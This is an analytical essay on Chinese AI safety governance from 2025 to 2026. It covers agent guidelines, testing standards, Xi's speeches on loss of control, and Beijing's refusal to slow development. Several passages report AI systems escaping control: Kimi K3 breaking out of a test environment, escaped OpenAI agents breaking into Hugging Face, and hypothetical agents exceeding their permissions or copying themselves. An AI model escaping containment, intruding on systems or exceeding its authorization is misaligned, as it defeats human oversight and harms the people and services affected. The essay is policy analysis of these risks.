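Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 is voluntary, though parts of it may become rules fairly soon. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organizations to help write a standard on grading risks. However, the first of the planned standards to take effect covered labels for AI-generated content.

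Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for both versions is domestic, even though each came with an official English translation. The CAC presented version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on loss of control are better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe than a diplomatic speech would be.

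### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

AI agents can spend a user's money when booking travel or delete the files they manage. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A CAC official told reporters that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized operations and "loss of behavioral control". The official also cited Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring and emergency response.

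The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for tools that help people discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. If a company's agent started sending customer records to the wrong addresses, monitoring software would have to detect the unusual traffic, and a person or a second program would have to step in and block further messages. The company would then have to repair the damage, which is often the hardest step because the records can't be unsent.

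The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as a requirement on developers. The translated wording is weaker because it only calls for developing security tools, and it appears in a chapter on strengthening the industry's technical foundations.

On decisions, the regulators were more exact. They want clear boundaries between three kinds:

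- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorized them;
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Even for the third kind, users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it, and the agent must not go beyond what they authorized. The guidelines don't specify when users can exercise that final say. An agent that must ask before each step has little autonomy, but the power to overrule it afterwards is of little use once a payment has gone through. Developers will have to sort ordinary product features, such as placing orders or emailing customers, into the three kinds.

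"Loss of operational control" appears in a list of technical risks alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. There is no mention of an AI that copies itself or seeks power. The regulators here seem to fear an agent that exceeds its permissions, which is a smaller problem than the one in the two frameworks but already a practical one.

The parts most likely to bind developers apply to particular industries. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office agents, self-assessment and their host platforms' rules will mostly be enough. The regulators also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

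Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The guidelines list 19 areas for using agents, including courts, power grids and the guidance of public opinion. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American fears about agents are overstated, because those fears depend on an agent having unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down.

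This is a reasonable answer for an office assistant, but it doesn't address the frameworks' scenario of an AI that obtains resources nobody gave it. It also depends on technical limits working, and they can fail. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that its testing environment had failed to contain Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### The July 2026 initiative

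In July 2026 the CAC and other parties proposed an international initiative on AI agents at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The initiative is mainly about using common identities, interfaces and standards to help agents from different companies and countries work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* describes it as an invitation to cooperate, not a binding agreement.

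In its first clause, controllability is a stage that the technology should move beyond. In the Chinese text, which the Beijing News published, the CAC calls on countries to help groups of agents evolve from "controllable interaction" (可控交互) to "autonomous coordination" (自主协同). The CAC probably meant only that agents should coordinate without step-by-step instructions, not that people should give up control. But the wording fits badly with years of official demands that AI stay controllable. It also uses 自主, the word for "independent" in the phrase "independent and controllable", to describe the autonomy of machines.

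One of the ten clauses deals with safety. In it, the CAC asks for safeguards throughout an agent's life cycle, responsible release and use of agents, and respect for a "red line" of human dignity. The clause omits loss of control and leaving the final decision to the user, both of which are in the May guidelines. The appeal may have had to be vaguer because it was addressed to foreign governments, and its main subject was interoperability. Still, the CAC did not ask other countries for tools to block a misbehaving agent, which it had asked Chinese developers for two months earlier.

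### What developers must test before release

The testing standard for generative AI applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. A company first samples each source of its training data and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then puts together at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks on the official list, and updates them every month. For the model to pass, at least 90 percent of its sampled answers must be free of all of those risks, according to CSET's translation.

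The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The second set has to include questions about China's system, image, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refuses all political questions would fail.

Eight of the 31 risks come under the heading of violating core socialist values. Three of these are plainly political: inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity and social stability. Others of the eight, such as promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods, would worry most governments. The remaining 23 risks include discrimination, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and inaccurate answers in fields like medicine.

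The weighting is clearer from the minimum numbers of questions. A company needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and for each of nine kinds of discrimination, but only 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400, or about 35 percent, fall under core socialist values. The standard also requires a library of banned or suspect keywords, with at least 200 for each of those eight risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

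The 31 risks do not include loss of human control. Evaluators would not detect it with this method, because they judge the content of answers, and an agent can produce acceptable text while exceeding its permissions. A model could get full marks without being tested on whether it can copy itself.

The standard's scope and timing could explain part of this gap. It covers public chatbots, and an earlier draft dates from May 2024, before TC260 published the loss-of-control scenario. But TC260 administers the standard, CNCERT-CC helped write it, and the final version came out seven months after the first framework, so the bodies that wrote about an AI seizing control had time to add a test for it. They may have thought such tests were too immature, or the danger too remote to delay a product launch.

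Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined how the content rules affect chatbots. He used a set of sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies had helped create, in which efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity". He asked Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs.

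GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 recommended no programs and only described the government's work to preserve the cultures of all ethnic groups. Qwen3 recommended some programs, but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder to stay within the bounds of national unity. GLM-4.5's reply to another question from the set denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process".

The test was small, and Colville did not report how many times he asked each question or include a foreign model for comparison. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so the contrast between Qwen3 and the other two may not mean much. The test does suggest that the content rules affect the models themselves. Colville put the question to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so a filter in DeepSeek's own app is unlikely to explain the answer.

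### What the laboratories promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI and Huawei, signed a public pledge on AI safety. The pledge proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe answers. Scott Singer read it as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

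Colville disagrees. Ten of the 17 companies also contributed to the testing standard, so Colville thinks that "safety" in the pledge probably means much the same as in the standard. But the overlap is weak evidence for this, because any company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to help write the CAC's tests, whatever else its engineers worry about. Alibaba and Huawei also contributed to Framework 2.0, so the same reasoning would imply that they believe AI could compete with humanity for control.

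The standard requires companies to tell users about a chatbot's limitations, its underlying models and its handling of personal data, but not whether they tested it for deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown. Reporting on loss of control is therefore voluntary, which makes it harder to establish whether companies test for it. Colville acknowledges that Chinese companies have their own safety benchmarks, which vary from one company to another, so the gap in the official rules doesn't prove that nobody is testing.

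Developers may also commission outside assessments, but China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has called for. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating the most advanced risks lags behind the US system, though they expect the Party to invest in it. They think Beijing prefers to pursue safety through technical standards and evaluations rather than heavier regulation.

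### The reasons for control

These texts mostly justify control as a way to avoid harm. Wang says version 2.0 is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The principles of version 1.0 include safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but TC260 listed this beside protecting citizens' rights and benefiting humanity, and did not claim that control would make China stronger than its rivals. TC260 also called for equal emphasis on development and security, the usual pair of goals.

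The agent guidelines go further, requiring an agent to stay within its user's authorization and allowing regulators to bar agents from sensitive fields. The regulators did not say whether a country that ignored such rules would gain an advantage.

Sheehan and Singer suggest another motive for restraint, the fear that an AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. That fear could give Beijing a strong reason to hold back a dangerous system even if it believed the system would make the country more powerful.

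The CAC's explanation of the agent guidelines comes closer to linking control with success. The official who answered reporters' questions described a pattern in which development and security "reinforce each other". That goes further than naming them as two goals, but it doesn't make either depend on the other.

A government research institute did state the link as a strict condition. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"). According to its preface, industry can achieve high-quality and sustainable development only if (只有当……才) a "safety core" is built into the "flywheel" of development. This is a claim about industry, and it extends to national advantage only on the assumption that a country's AI power depends on the health of its AI industry.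 Many Chinese officials would probably accept that assumption, given how the national plans define success. The academy's word for safety, anquan, is also broad, and can refer to stolen data as easily as to an AI that nobody can stop.

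## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had attended the conference in person. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) has five main passages on control. In the last, Xi applied the term "loss of control" (失控) specifically to AI, apparently for the first time. None of the five makes control a condition of national power. But the Chinese text of the last passage ties the need for control to the speed of AI's progress, a link missing from the official English translation.

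Xinhua published the full text in English the same afternoon, so readers could compare it with the Chinese. The Foreign Ministry's English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the demand that AI stay under human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. The ministry probably cut it to save space, since the full text came out about an hour and a half later.

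The audience included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Xi spent much of the speech offering developing countries training places, shared AI centers and a weather-warning system. His talk of humanity needs some discounting because the speech was partly diplomacy, but the speech still matters inside China. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that people across the Chinese system will quote Xi's words to advance their own goals, in everything from regulatory fights to grant applications.

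| Chinese | Official English | Result of the three-way test |
|---|---|---|
| 人类的可信工具 | "a trusted tool for humanity" | An ideal, none of the three |
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | A list of dangers, none of the three |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | Limit |
| 既跑得快又跑得稳 | "gallops with both speed and stability" | Paired goal |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Between a paired goal and a limit |

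### A trusted tool under human control

Xi made four proposals, on openness, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. He began the one on risk by asking countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable" (安全可控), then said that AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity. A tool has a user and no aims of its own, so "controllable" here seems to mean human control of the machine. Xi named humanity as the user, not China or the Party. But he was only describing what AI ought to be, and a leader who thought that an untrustworthy AI could still win a war might say the same thing.

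Xi next mentioned "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Sheehan traces this wording to the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. In that document, inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example from flaws in models and algorithms or poor training data. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society and on how people think, including those that follow from misuse. Kristy Loke thinks the distinction overlaps with Western concerns about misaligned AI and misuse, even if the language differs. The overlap is only partial. The categories are based on where a risk starts rather than how severe it could be, so inherent risks would include both a model that deceives its testers and one that recommends the wrong dose of a drug because its training data was bad.

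The demand that AI be "always under human control" is the clearest of the five passages. It sets a limit, and it can only refer to people controlling AI. The wording comes from the 2021 ethical norms and Xi's 2023 initiative. Just before it, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen what the official English calls "the line of security". Sheehan would translate the Chinese term, 安全底线, more directly as the "safety bottom line", a common idea in Chinese writing on national security. A bottom line is a minimum that must hold whatever happens, so the limit is a little firmer in Chinese.

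The means of enforcing it are less impressive. Sheehan warns readers who care about AI safety not to read too much into "emergency response", because China's first technical document on the subject for generative AI dealt mainly with content, though it also covered data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. A team can learn to take down a chatbot's illegal answers within minutes and still know little about how to stop an agent that is copying itself to other servers.

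### Whose security?

At the end of the same paragraph, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (泛化国家安全概念) in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but it was the target. Ng and Chan describe the line as a longstanding Chinese objection and mention it alongside the American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, mentions export controls and corporate blacklists. Ma also reports that Donald Trump had shortly before accused China, on prime-time television, of the "largest compromise of election data in history".

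Xi therefore uses anquan in two ways in one paragraph, first for something every country should want from AI and then for an excuse that one country uses to hold others back. He was asking his audience to accept the concern about dangerous AI while rejecting American chip controls, which Washington also defends on security grounds. His complaint also reflects how he sees power, because he would have less reason to object to the restrictions if he thought falling behind in AI would do China little harm.

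### The fine horse

Later in the speech, Xi discussed China's own record, saying that the government was improving its laws and ethical rules to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He said this would make AI a "thousand-li horse" (千里马) that runs both fast and steadily. A horse that can cover a thousand li (about 500 kilometers) in a day is a traditional Chinese image of exceptional ability. The official translation uses "fine steed".

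This is a paired goal, and the grammar (既……又……, "both … and …") gives the two halves equal weight. Xi did not mention a race, a rival or a fall, though one could argue that the image implies more than a paired goal, since a racehorse that stumbles doesn't win. He didn't mention a rider either, but a state media commentary on the conference (Xinhua, 2026) added the verb 驾驭, to drive or rein in, which implies that someone is in charge of the horse.

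The official English version translates the three-part phrase as "safe, secure and controllable". It in effect translates anquan twice, as "safe" and as "secure", and drops "reliable" (可靠). Reliability is a separate requirement from controllability. A factory robot that stops whenever its operator presses a button is controllable, but it isn't reliable if it also drops every tenth part.

The other change is at the start of the sentence. In Chinese, Xi said that China always gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), which is the standard doctrine. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so foreign readers don't see that the government balances safety against growth.

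### The closing sentence

The translation of the closing sentence errs the other way, making Xi sound less concerned than he did in Chinese. In the official translation, Xi says that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", countries must keep it beneficial, make oversight precise and effective, and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

The Chinese has a different structure, 越是……越要 ("the more … the more"). A closer translation would be "the more AI races ahead, the more correctly we must fix its direction toward good, the more precisely we must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly we must perfect measures against loss of control." The phrase for racing ahead, 一日千里, literally means "a thousand li in a day", so Xi was also returning to his earlier image of a horse's pace.

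Xi worried twice in the speech about rules lagging behind the technology, and the English translation loses this concern both times. A regulator that revises its rules once a year could claim to be "constantly refining" them, as the English puts it, even if AI started to improve twice as fast. It would still fall short of the Chinese wording, which requires rules to keep pace with the technology. Earlier in the speech, Xi asked how governance can "keep up" (跟上) when technology challenges ethics, which the English turns into a question about "adaptive governance".

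The sentence specifies how development bears on control, rather than only pairing the two as goals. Xi did not say what should happen if the measures can't keep up. Read strictly, the sentence could mean that development must then wait. It fits at least as well with the view that AI will speed up regardless and officials must work faster. Beijing later refused to join calls for a slowdown, which suggests that the leadership understands it this way. Nothing in the sentence implies that a country would lose power by letting control lag.

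Xi's phrase "loss of control" can be read in more than one way. In its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, presents the sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. Sheehan is more careful, noting that Chinese officials also use the phrase for industrial systems that go wrong. Xi's demand for human control earlier in the speech supports MIRI's reading, as does his first question to the audience, about how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. But he did not describe how control might be lost, and MIRI has an obvious interest in finding a partner in Beijing.

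### What Xi told China's scientists

Nine days earlier, on 8 July, Xi had addressed about 4,300 people at a national science and technology meeting in Beijing. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full Chinese text. He said that the "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. He asked for technology that is "safe and controllable" (安全可控), and for better risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

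Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". English readers had little chance to notice this change because the state news agency's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), includes the request for "security and controllability" but omits the double-edged sword metaphor.

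This speech is a useful check on the Shanghai speech because the audience was domestic and Xi talked openly about national strength. He said that scientific and technological strength and the capacity to innovate were increasingly becoming a country's core competitiveness (核心竞争力), and he did not include control in this account of where power comes from. Controllability came in the last of six points, after research organization, industry, young talent, funding and evaluation. There Xi paired advanced research with a high level of security, but he was talking about all science and technology and named the life sciences alongside AI. If Xi believed that uncontrolled AI adds nothing to a country's strength, the passage on competitiveness would have been a natural place to tell the people who build AI.

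### The *Qiushi* essay

On 15 July, two days before the Shanghai speech, the Party journal *Qiushi* published *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* under the pen name Wen Ping. The title matches Xi's phrase "trusted tool", and the essay ends by quoting his remarks to the scientists. It also contains a sentence with the same structure as the last sentence of his speech: the more powerful the technology and the more precise the algorithm, the more promptly (及时) institutions must keep pace. Xi's speechwriters and the journal's editors evidently worked from the same ideas.

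Wen Ping fears that people will stop judging for themselves and accept whatever the algorithm produces, and that human work will shrink to labeling data. AI would decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public could neither understand nor question it. People would then be "data nodes" and no longer the masters of technology. To support this, the essay cites Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not dominate people, and Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a utensil. It does not, however, mention an AI that resists shutdown or seizes resources.

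Control in this sense can be lost even when every machine works as intended. Suppose a bank lets a model decide on loans, the model does exactly what the bank wants, and the staff gradually forget how to assess a borrower. An engineer could switch the model off at any time, so the bank meets the 2021 definition of human control, but Wen Ping would still say that the people have lost control. The essay's remedies follow from this diagnosis: laws on algorithmic decisions, ethics reviews, accountability for companies, and teaching the public how AI works.

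The essay does say that people can put an implement to full use only when the Way (道, roughly the right principles) governs it (以道驭器，器方能尽其用). The English translation weakens this condition by using "when" instead of "only when". The essay also says that only an ever-tighter web of people-centered rules can ensure that AI truly benefits humanity. These conditions come closer to the third category than anything in Xi's speech, but they make human benefit depend on control. Wen Ping did not claim that a state with badly governed AI would be weaker than its rivals.

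### How specialists read the speech

In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati described firm human control as a precondition, in the Party's view, for the future that Xi sketched, in which people work alongside intelligent machines and AI in the physical world raises growth and well-being. This is the closest that any of the forum's contributors came to finding a condition in the speech. However, it is Arcesati's account of what the Party believes, and Xi himself never said "only if". In her account, control is a condition for using AI successfully across society, rather than for national power. Chinese planners could link the two by arguing that a country gains from AI by adopting it widely, but Xi did not make that argument.

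Arcesati doubts that the leaders are worried about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. The phrase "inherent" risks might indicate concern about flaws in how models are designed, and perhaps about models behaving unpredictably. But Arcesati reads the *Qiushi* essay as a sign that the Party is leaning toward a broader idea of human control, including human judgment and power, whereas Western debates emphasize existential risk from superintelligence. Zhu Konglin, a scholar, expressed both kinds of concern in comments in the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026). Zhu said that AI systems can now produce outputs people can't fully predict, and wanted a red line in place before rapid development, that AI serves people and never dominates them. Zhu also discussed the fear of being replaced and the need to preserve human warmth and moral judgment.

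Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks the speech was notable mainly for how early Xi raised the risks. Leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it briefly among other governance topics, but in Shanghai it was the second of Xi's four points. Safety still came last in his speech at the science meeting, though Lu counts that speech as part of the same shift because Xi said more about safety than usual. Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models approaching the frontier. While they lagged, decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought that regulating applications was enough. Now China wants credibility as a global leader and needs to reassure customers abroad. The Chinese company Moonshot timed the release of Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model, to coincide with the conference.

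Lu's account explains the timing of Xi's remarks better than the origin of the concern. In September 2024, when Chinese leaders still thought the country was behind, Chinese standards drafters had already published their scenario of an AI seizing control. The account also doesn't separate fear of China's own models from a wish to reassure buyers, as Lu acknowledges by asking whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. A government that fears its own models will test them even when no foreigners are watching, while speeches may be enough for one that mainly wants to reassure buyers.

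Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, alongside continued support for open-source AI. In a weekly recap, Trivium China summed up the message as a plan to compete hard while putting stability ahead of near-term gains. If that ranking held, it would be important evidence that Beijing was ready to give up some advantage for the sake of control, but Xi's own formula gave the two equal weight.

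The two halves of Schaefer's forecast are also hard to reconcile. Xi encouraged open source in his first proposal and asked for permanent human control in his second, but such control is hard to guarantee for models that anyone can download. Schaefer sees a commercial and political reason for staying open, since cheap Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Yet in July 2026 Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, according to press reports cited in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Arcesati couldn't tell whether such plans came from worry about alignment or from fear of leaking know-how.

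Two visitors to the conference had different impressions of how widely Xi's concern was shared. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that the comments "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, who talked to developers and to people close to the regulators, found that the laboratories gave little priority to loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. In his account, the laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance, and the regulators still thought mainly about information security and content.

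Both can be right, since Xi had only just spoken and the laboratories are still subject to earlier rules. The testing Schaefer expects would change those rules, but someone would need the power to carry it out. Triolo considers the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable body in China for evaluating advanced models, but he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

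## The state security minister's essay and the refusal to slow down

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. He listed six risks, none of which was AI escaping human control. At almost the same time, leaders of American AI laboratories called for slower development. Beijing rejected the idea, although Xi had asked in July for measures against loss of control.

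### A contest among major powers

*国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, gives the essay's opening in the original Chinese. Chen calls AI the "main battlefield" (主战场) of global technological competition and a "new track" (新赛道) in the strategic rivalry of major powers. "Track" is also common business jargon in Chinese for a promising new field. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) combines the two phrases into a "new strategic battleground among major powers", which sounds more warlike than the Chinese.

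Chen then goes through eight points of guidance from Xi (translated by David Cowhig in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). According to the first, those who seize the opportunities in new sectors such as AI will grasp the pulse of the times. The second makes innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Chen does not say whether a country that ignored this limit would lose anything.

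Elsewhere in the essay, Chen asks officials, as usual, both to see the opportunities and seize the lead and to recognize the risks and hold the bottom line. He goes slightly further in the opening, where he calls for using "high-level security" (高水平安全) and efficient governance to promote AI's healthy development. This makes security a means to development, though he doesn't claim that development would fail without it.

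### The six risks

The financial site JRJ reposted Chen's list in Chinese as *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("AI development brings six major risks and challenges"). The last column below classifies the risks by who or what Chen fears losing control to.

| Chen's risk, in order | Main source of the danger | Nearest sense of "controllable" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Hostile forces spreading rumors with AI | Control of content |
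| 2. Cyberattack | States and groups with AI hacking tools | Network security |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies, careless users and insecure software | Network security |
| 4. Unbalanced technological development | Countries that restrict exports and dominate standards | Independence |
| 5. Strain on social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws | Human control, in part |
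| 6. Changes in warfare | Armies with better algorithms | None clearly |

Chen begins his discussion of political security by noting that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026. Each day, its models were processing over 140 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He fears that enemies will use deepfakes and automated accounts to wage "cognitive warfare" cheaply and on a large scale.

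Chen puts political security first, a change of emphasis from the ministry's earlier list. In November 2023 the ministry warned of data theft, cyberattack, and risks to economic and military security, among others, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Political security is not among the four risks the firm names.

The second risk concerns two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen thinks they mark a stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. The third concerns open-source agents such as one nicknamed "lobster" (龙虾), which became a craze in China in early 2026. A user could lose control of the agent to an intruder who takes over its permissions on the user's device.

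The fifth risk is the one most closely related to human control of AI. Chen mentions "black box" algorithms, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when a system makes decisions automatically, and laws that often lag behind the technology. All three problems can arise even when the owner can still switch the system off.

For the sixth, Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he thinks AI moved from a supporting role to a key one. Whoever (谁能……谁就能) can use algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely, he writes, can take the initiative on the battlefield. He doesn't include control among these conditions or ask for the power to stop a system, and even an accurate system can be impossible to call back. Accurate judgment does arguably imply some control, since a weapon that picks the wrong targets is no use to its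 owner.

### Security without human control

"Security" is the right translation of *anquan* for most of this list, because in five of the six risks the danger comes mainly from people. An AI can be fully under human control and still threaten security in Chen's sense. For example, a program that produces fake videos of Chinese leaders may follow every instruction its user gives. An American hacking model would be more dangerous to China if its operators could direct it reliably than if it acted outside their control.

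Engineers could also lose control of a model without any enemy gaining from it, for example if one in a Chinese laboratory copied itself to another server and then did nothing. Nothing on Chen's list clearly covers that case.

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service, so its minister can be expected to write about spies and saboteurs. That explains much of the essay's focus. The omission is therefore weak evidence about the leadership as a whole, especially since the regulator that publishes the magazine also oversaw the two frameworks that describe an AI seizing control. But the essay does show that a senior official could write about AI risk two months after Xi's Shanghai speech without making loss of control a main heading.

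English headlines can obscure the difference between the Chinese minister's warning about AI and American ones. The title of Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) is accurate, but someone who saw only that a Chinese minister had warned about AI, in the same week as American warnings of human extinction, might think the minister and the Americans feared the same thing.

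### What Chen wants done

According to China Daily's summary, Chen proposes closer coordination among government departments and stronger security reviews. He wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, more research on where AI is heading, and faster work on laws covering AI from research to use. He also calls for more research on the basic principles of AI and on key technologies, including chips and software.

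Some of this could help people keep control of AI. A law that applies at the research stage could cover a dangerous model before its release, and a monitoring platform could watch for AI agents that exceed their permissions as well as for foreign hackers. But Chen didn't ask anyone to slow AI development, and the work on chips would speed it up in China. He also promised to oppose "hegemonism and technological barriers".

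### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported on 14 September that Beijing had dismissed the American calls. According to a headline in The Straits Times, the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under *People's Daily*, attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. That accusation is about the motives of the people proposing a slowdown, so a writer could make it whether they believed advanced AI was safe or were terrified of it.

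The proposal was easy to distrust because it would leave China out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested closer coordination among AI companies, the US government and other democracies, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site summarizing a Bloomberg report. At a BRICS summit that same weekend, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and Beijing invited members to develop large language models together, so China was recruiting partners for faster development while Americans were discussing slowing down.

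Chen's essay doesn't mention the calls, as InternetUA also notes. Magazine articles are usually finished some time before they appear, so he may not have known about the calls when he wrote it, and the essay shouldn't be read as a reply to them.

State media had already made a general case against restraint. In a commentary on Xi's speech on 19 July, Xinhua wrote that keeping AI safe and controllable was not meant to put "shackles" (枷锁) on its development. Xinhua called for governance to advance a step each time the technology did. On that view, regulators should speed up when control falls behind. The commentary also warned against letting AI get out of control and harm human welfare.

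A later column in *People's Daily*, published on 1 December, used stronger language about control, describing being safe and controllable as increasingly an important "precondition" (前提) of AI's high-quality development. This comes close to making control a condition for development, and it appeared more than two months after Beijing had refused to slow down. But the column makes the quality of development depend on control, and its title calls for "speeding up" (加快) the construction of a safe and controllable system. Its author evidently saw no conflict between the precondition and moving quickly.

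### Two interpretations of the refusal

One interpretation of the refusal is that Chinese leaders care little about control when it requires them to give something up. If they believed that an uncontrolled AI adds nothing to a country's power, they would lose nothing they valued by pausing until control caught up. They should have welcomed the proposal, or at least asked about its terms. Chen's account of the battlefield and Xinhua's remark about shackles both fit this interpretation.

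The argument assumes that a slowdown would hold back only systems that nobody can control. A general slowdown would also delay useful ones, such as the factory and hospital tools that China's plans depend on. A government could regard runaway AI as worthless and still want those tools as soon as possible, particularly if it thought its own models were manageable for now.

The other interpretation is that Beijing may value control but still distrust a proposal from the country in the lead. Chen's fourth risk shows the reason for this distrust. He accuses unnamed countries of using "national security" as a pretext for blacklists, export controls and closed ecosystems that hold others back. Someone who believes that would see an American company's appeal to safety as another pretext. China would also need a way to check that American laboratories had stopped, since a company can announce a pause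 and keep training in secret.

Models that can hack also give China a practical reason not to slow down. The Straits Times reports that when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the site investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more restricted American models had proved less useful. A minister who fears Mythos will want Chinese defenders to have an equally capable model, and a freeze that left Mythos in American hands would preserve the gap that worries him.

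Li Yan (2026) combined the two attitudes in *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* ("In the new intelligent era, why cling to old thinking about rivalry?"). Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to Chen's ministry. The October article accused Washington of Cold War thinking, citing chip controls, limits on computing power and investment bans. But Li also listed the possible loss of control of general AI (通用智能潜在失控) among cross-border risks, and argued that no single country can predict, regulate or master the technology alone. Li wanted restraint in competition and joint exploration of the unknown.

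So a Chinese author close to the security establishment can both distrust the United States and worry about loss of control. But Li had no decision to make, and it is easy to call for restraint in an article that puts most of the blame on the United States.

A third possibility is that some Chinese experts think the pace at the frontier matters less than Americans suppose. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma Jun 马俊, 2026), a *Global Times* report on a January conference in Chengdu, quotes Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who compared the AI contest to a marathon with a blurred finish line. Wu argued that the country that spreads AI most efficiently through its economy will win, even if another country makes the breakthroughs.

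Wu then said that the first obstacle to large-scale use of AI is a "security trust barrier" (安全信任壁垒). People must know how safe AI is before they dare to use it. Power companies, banks and government offices need to know how much damage an error could do and who would be responsible, and regulators need ways to measure safety and deal with failures.

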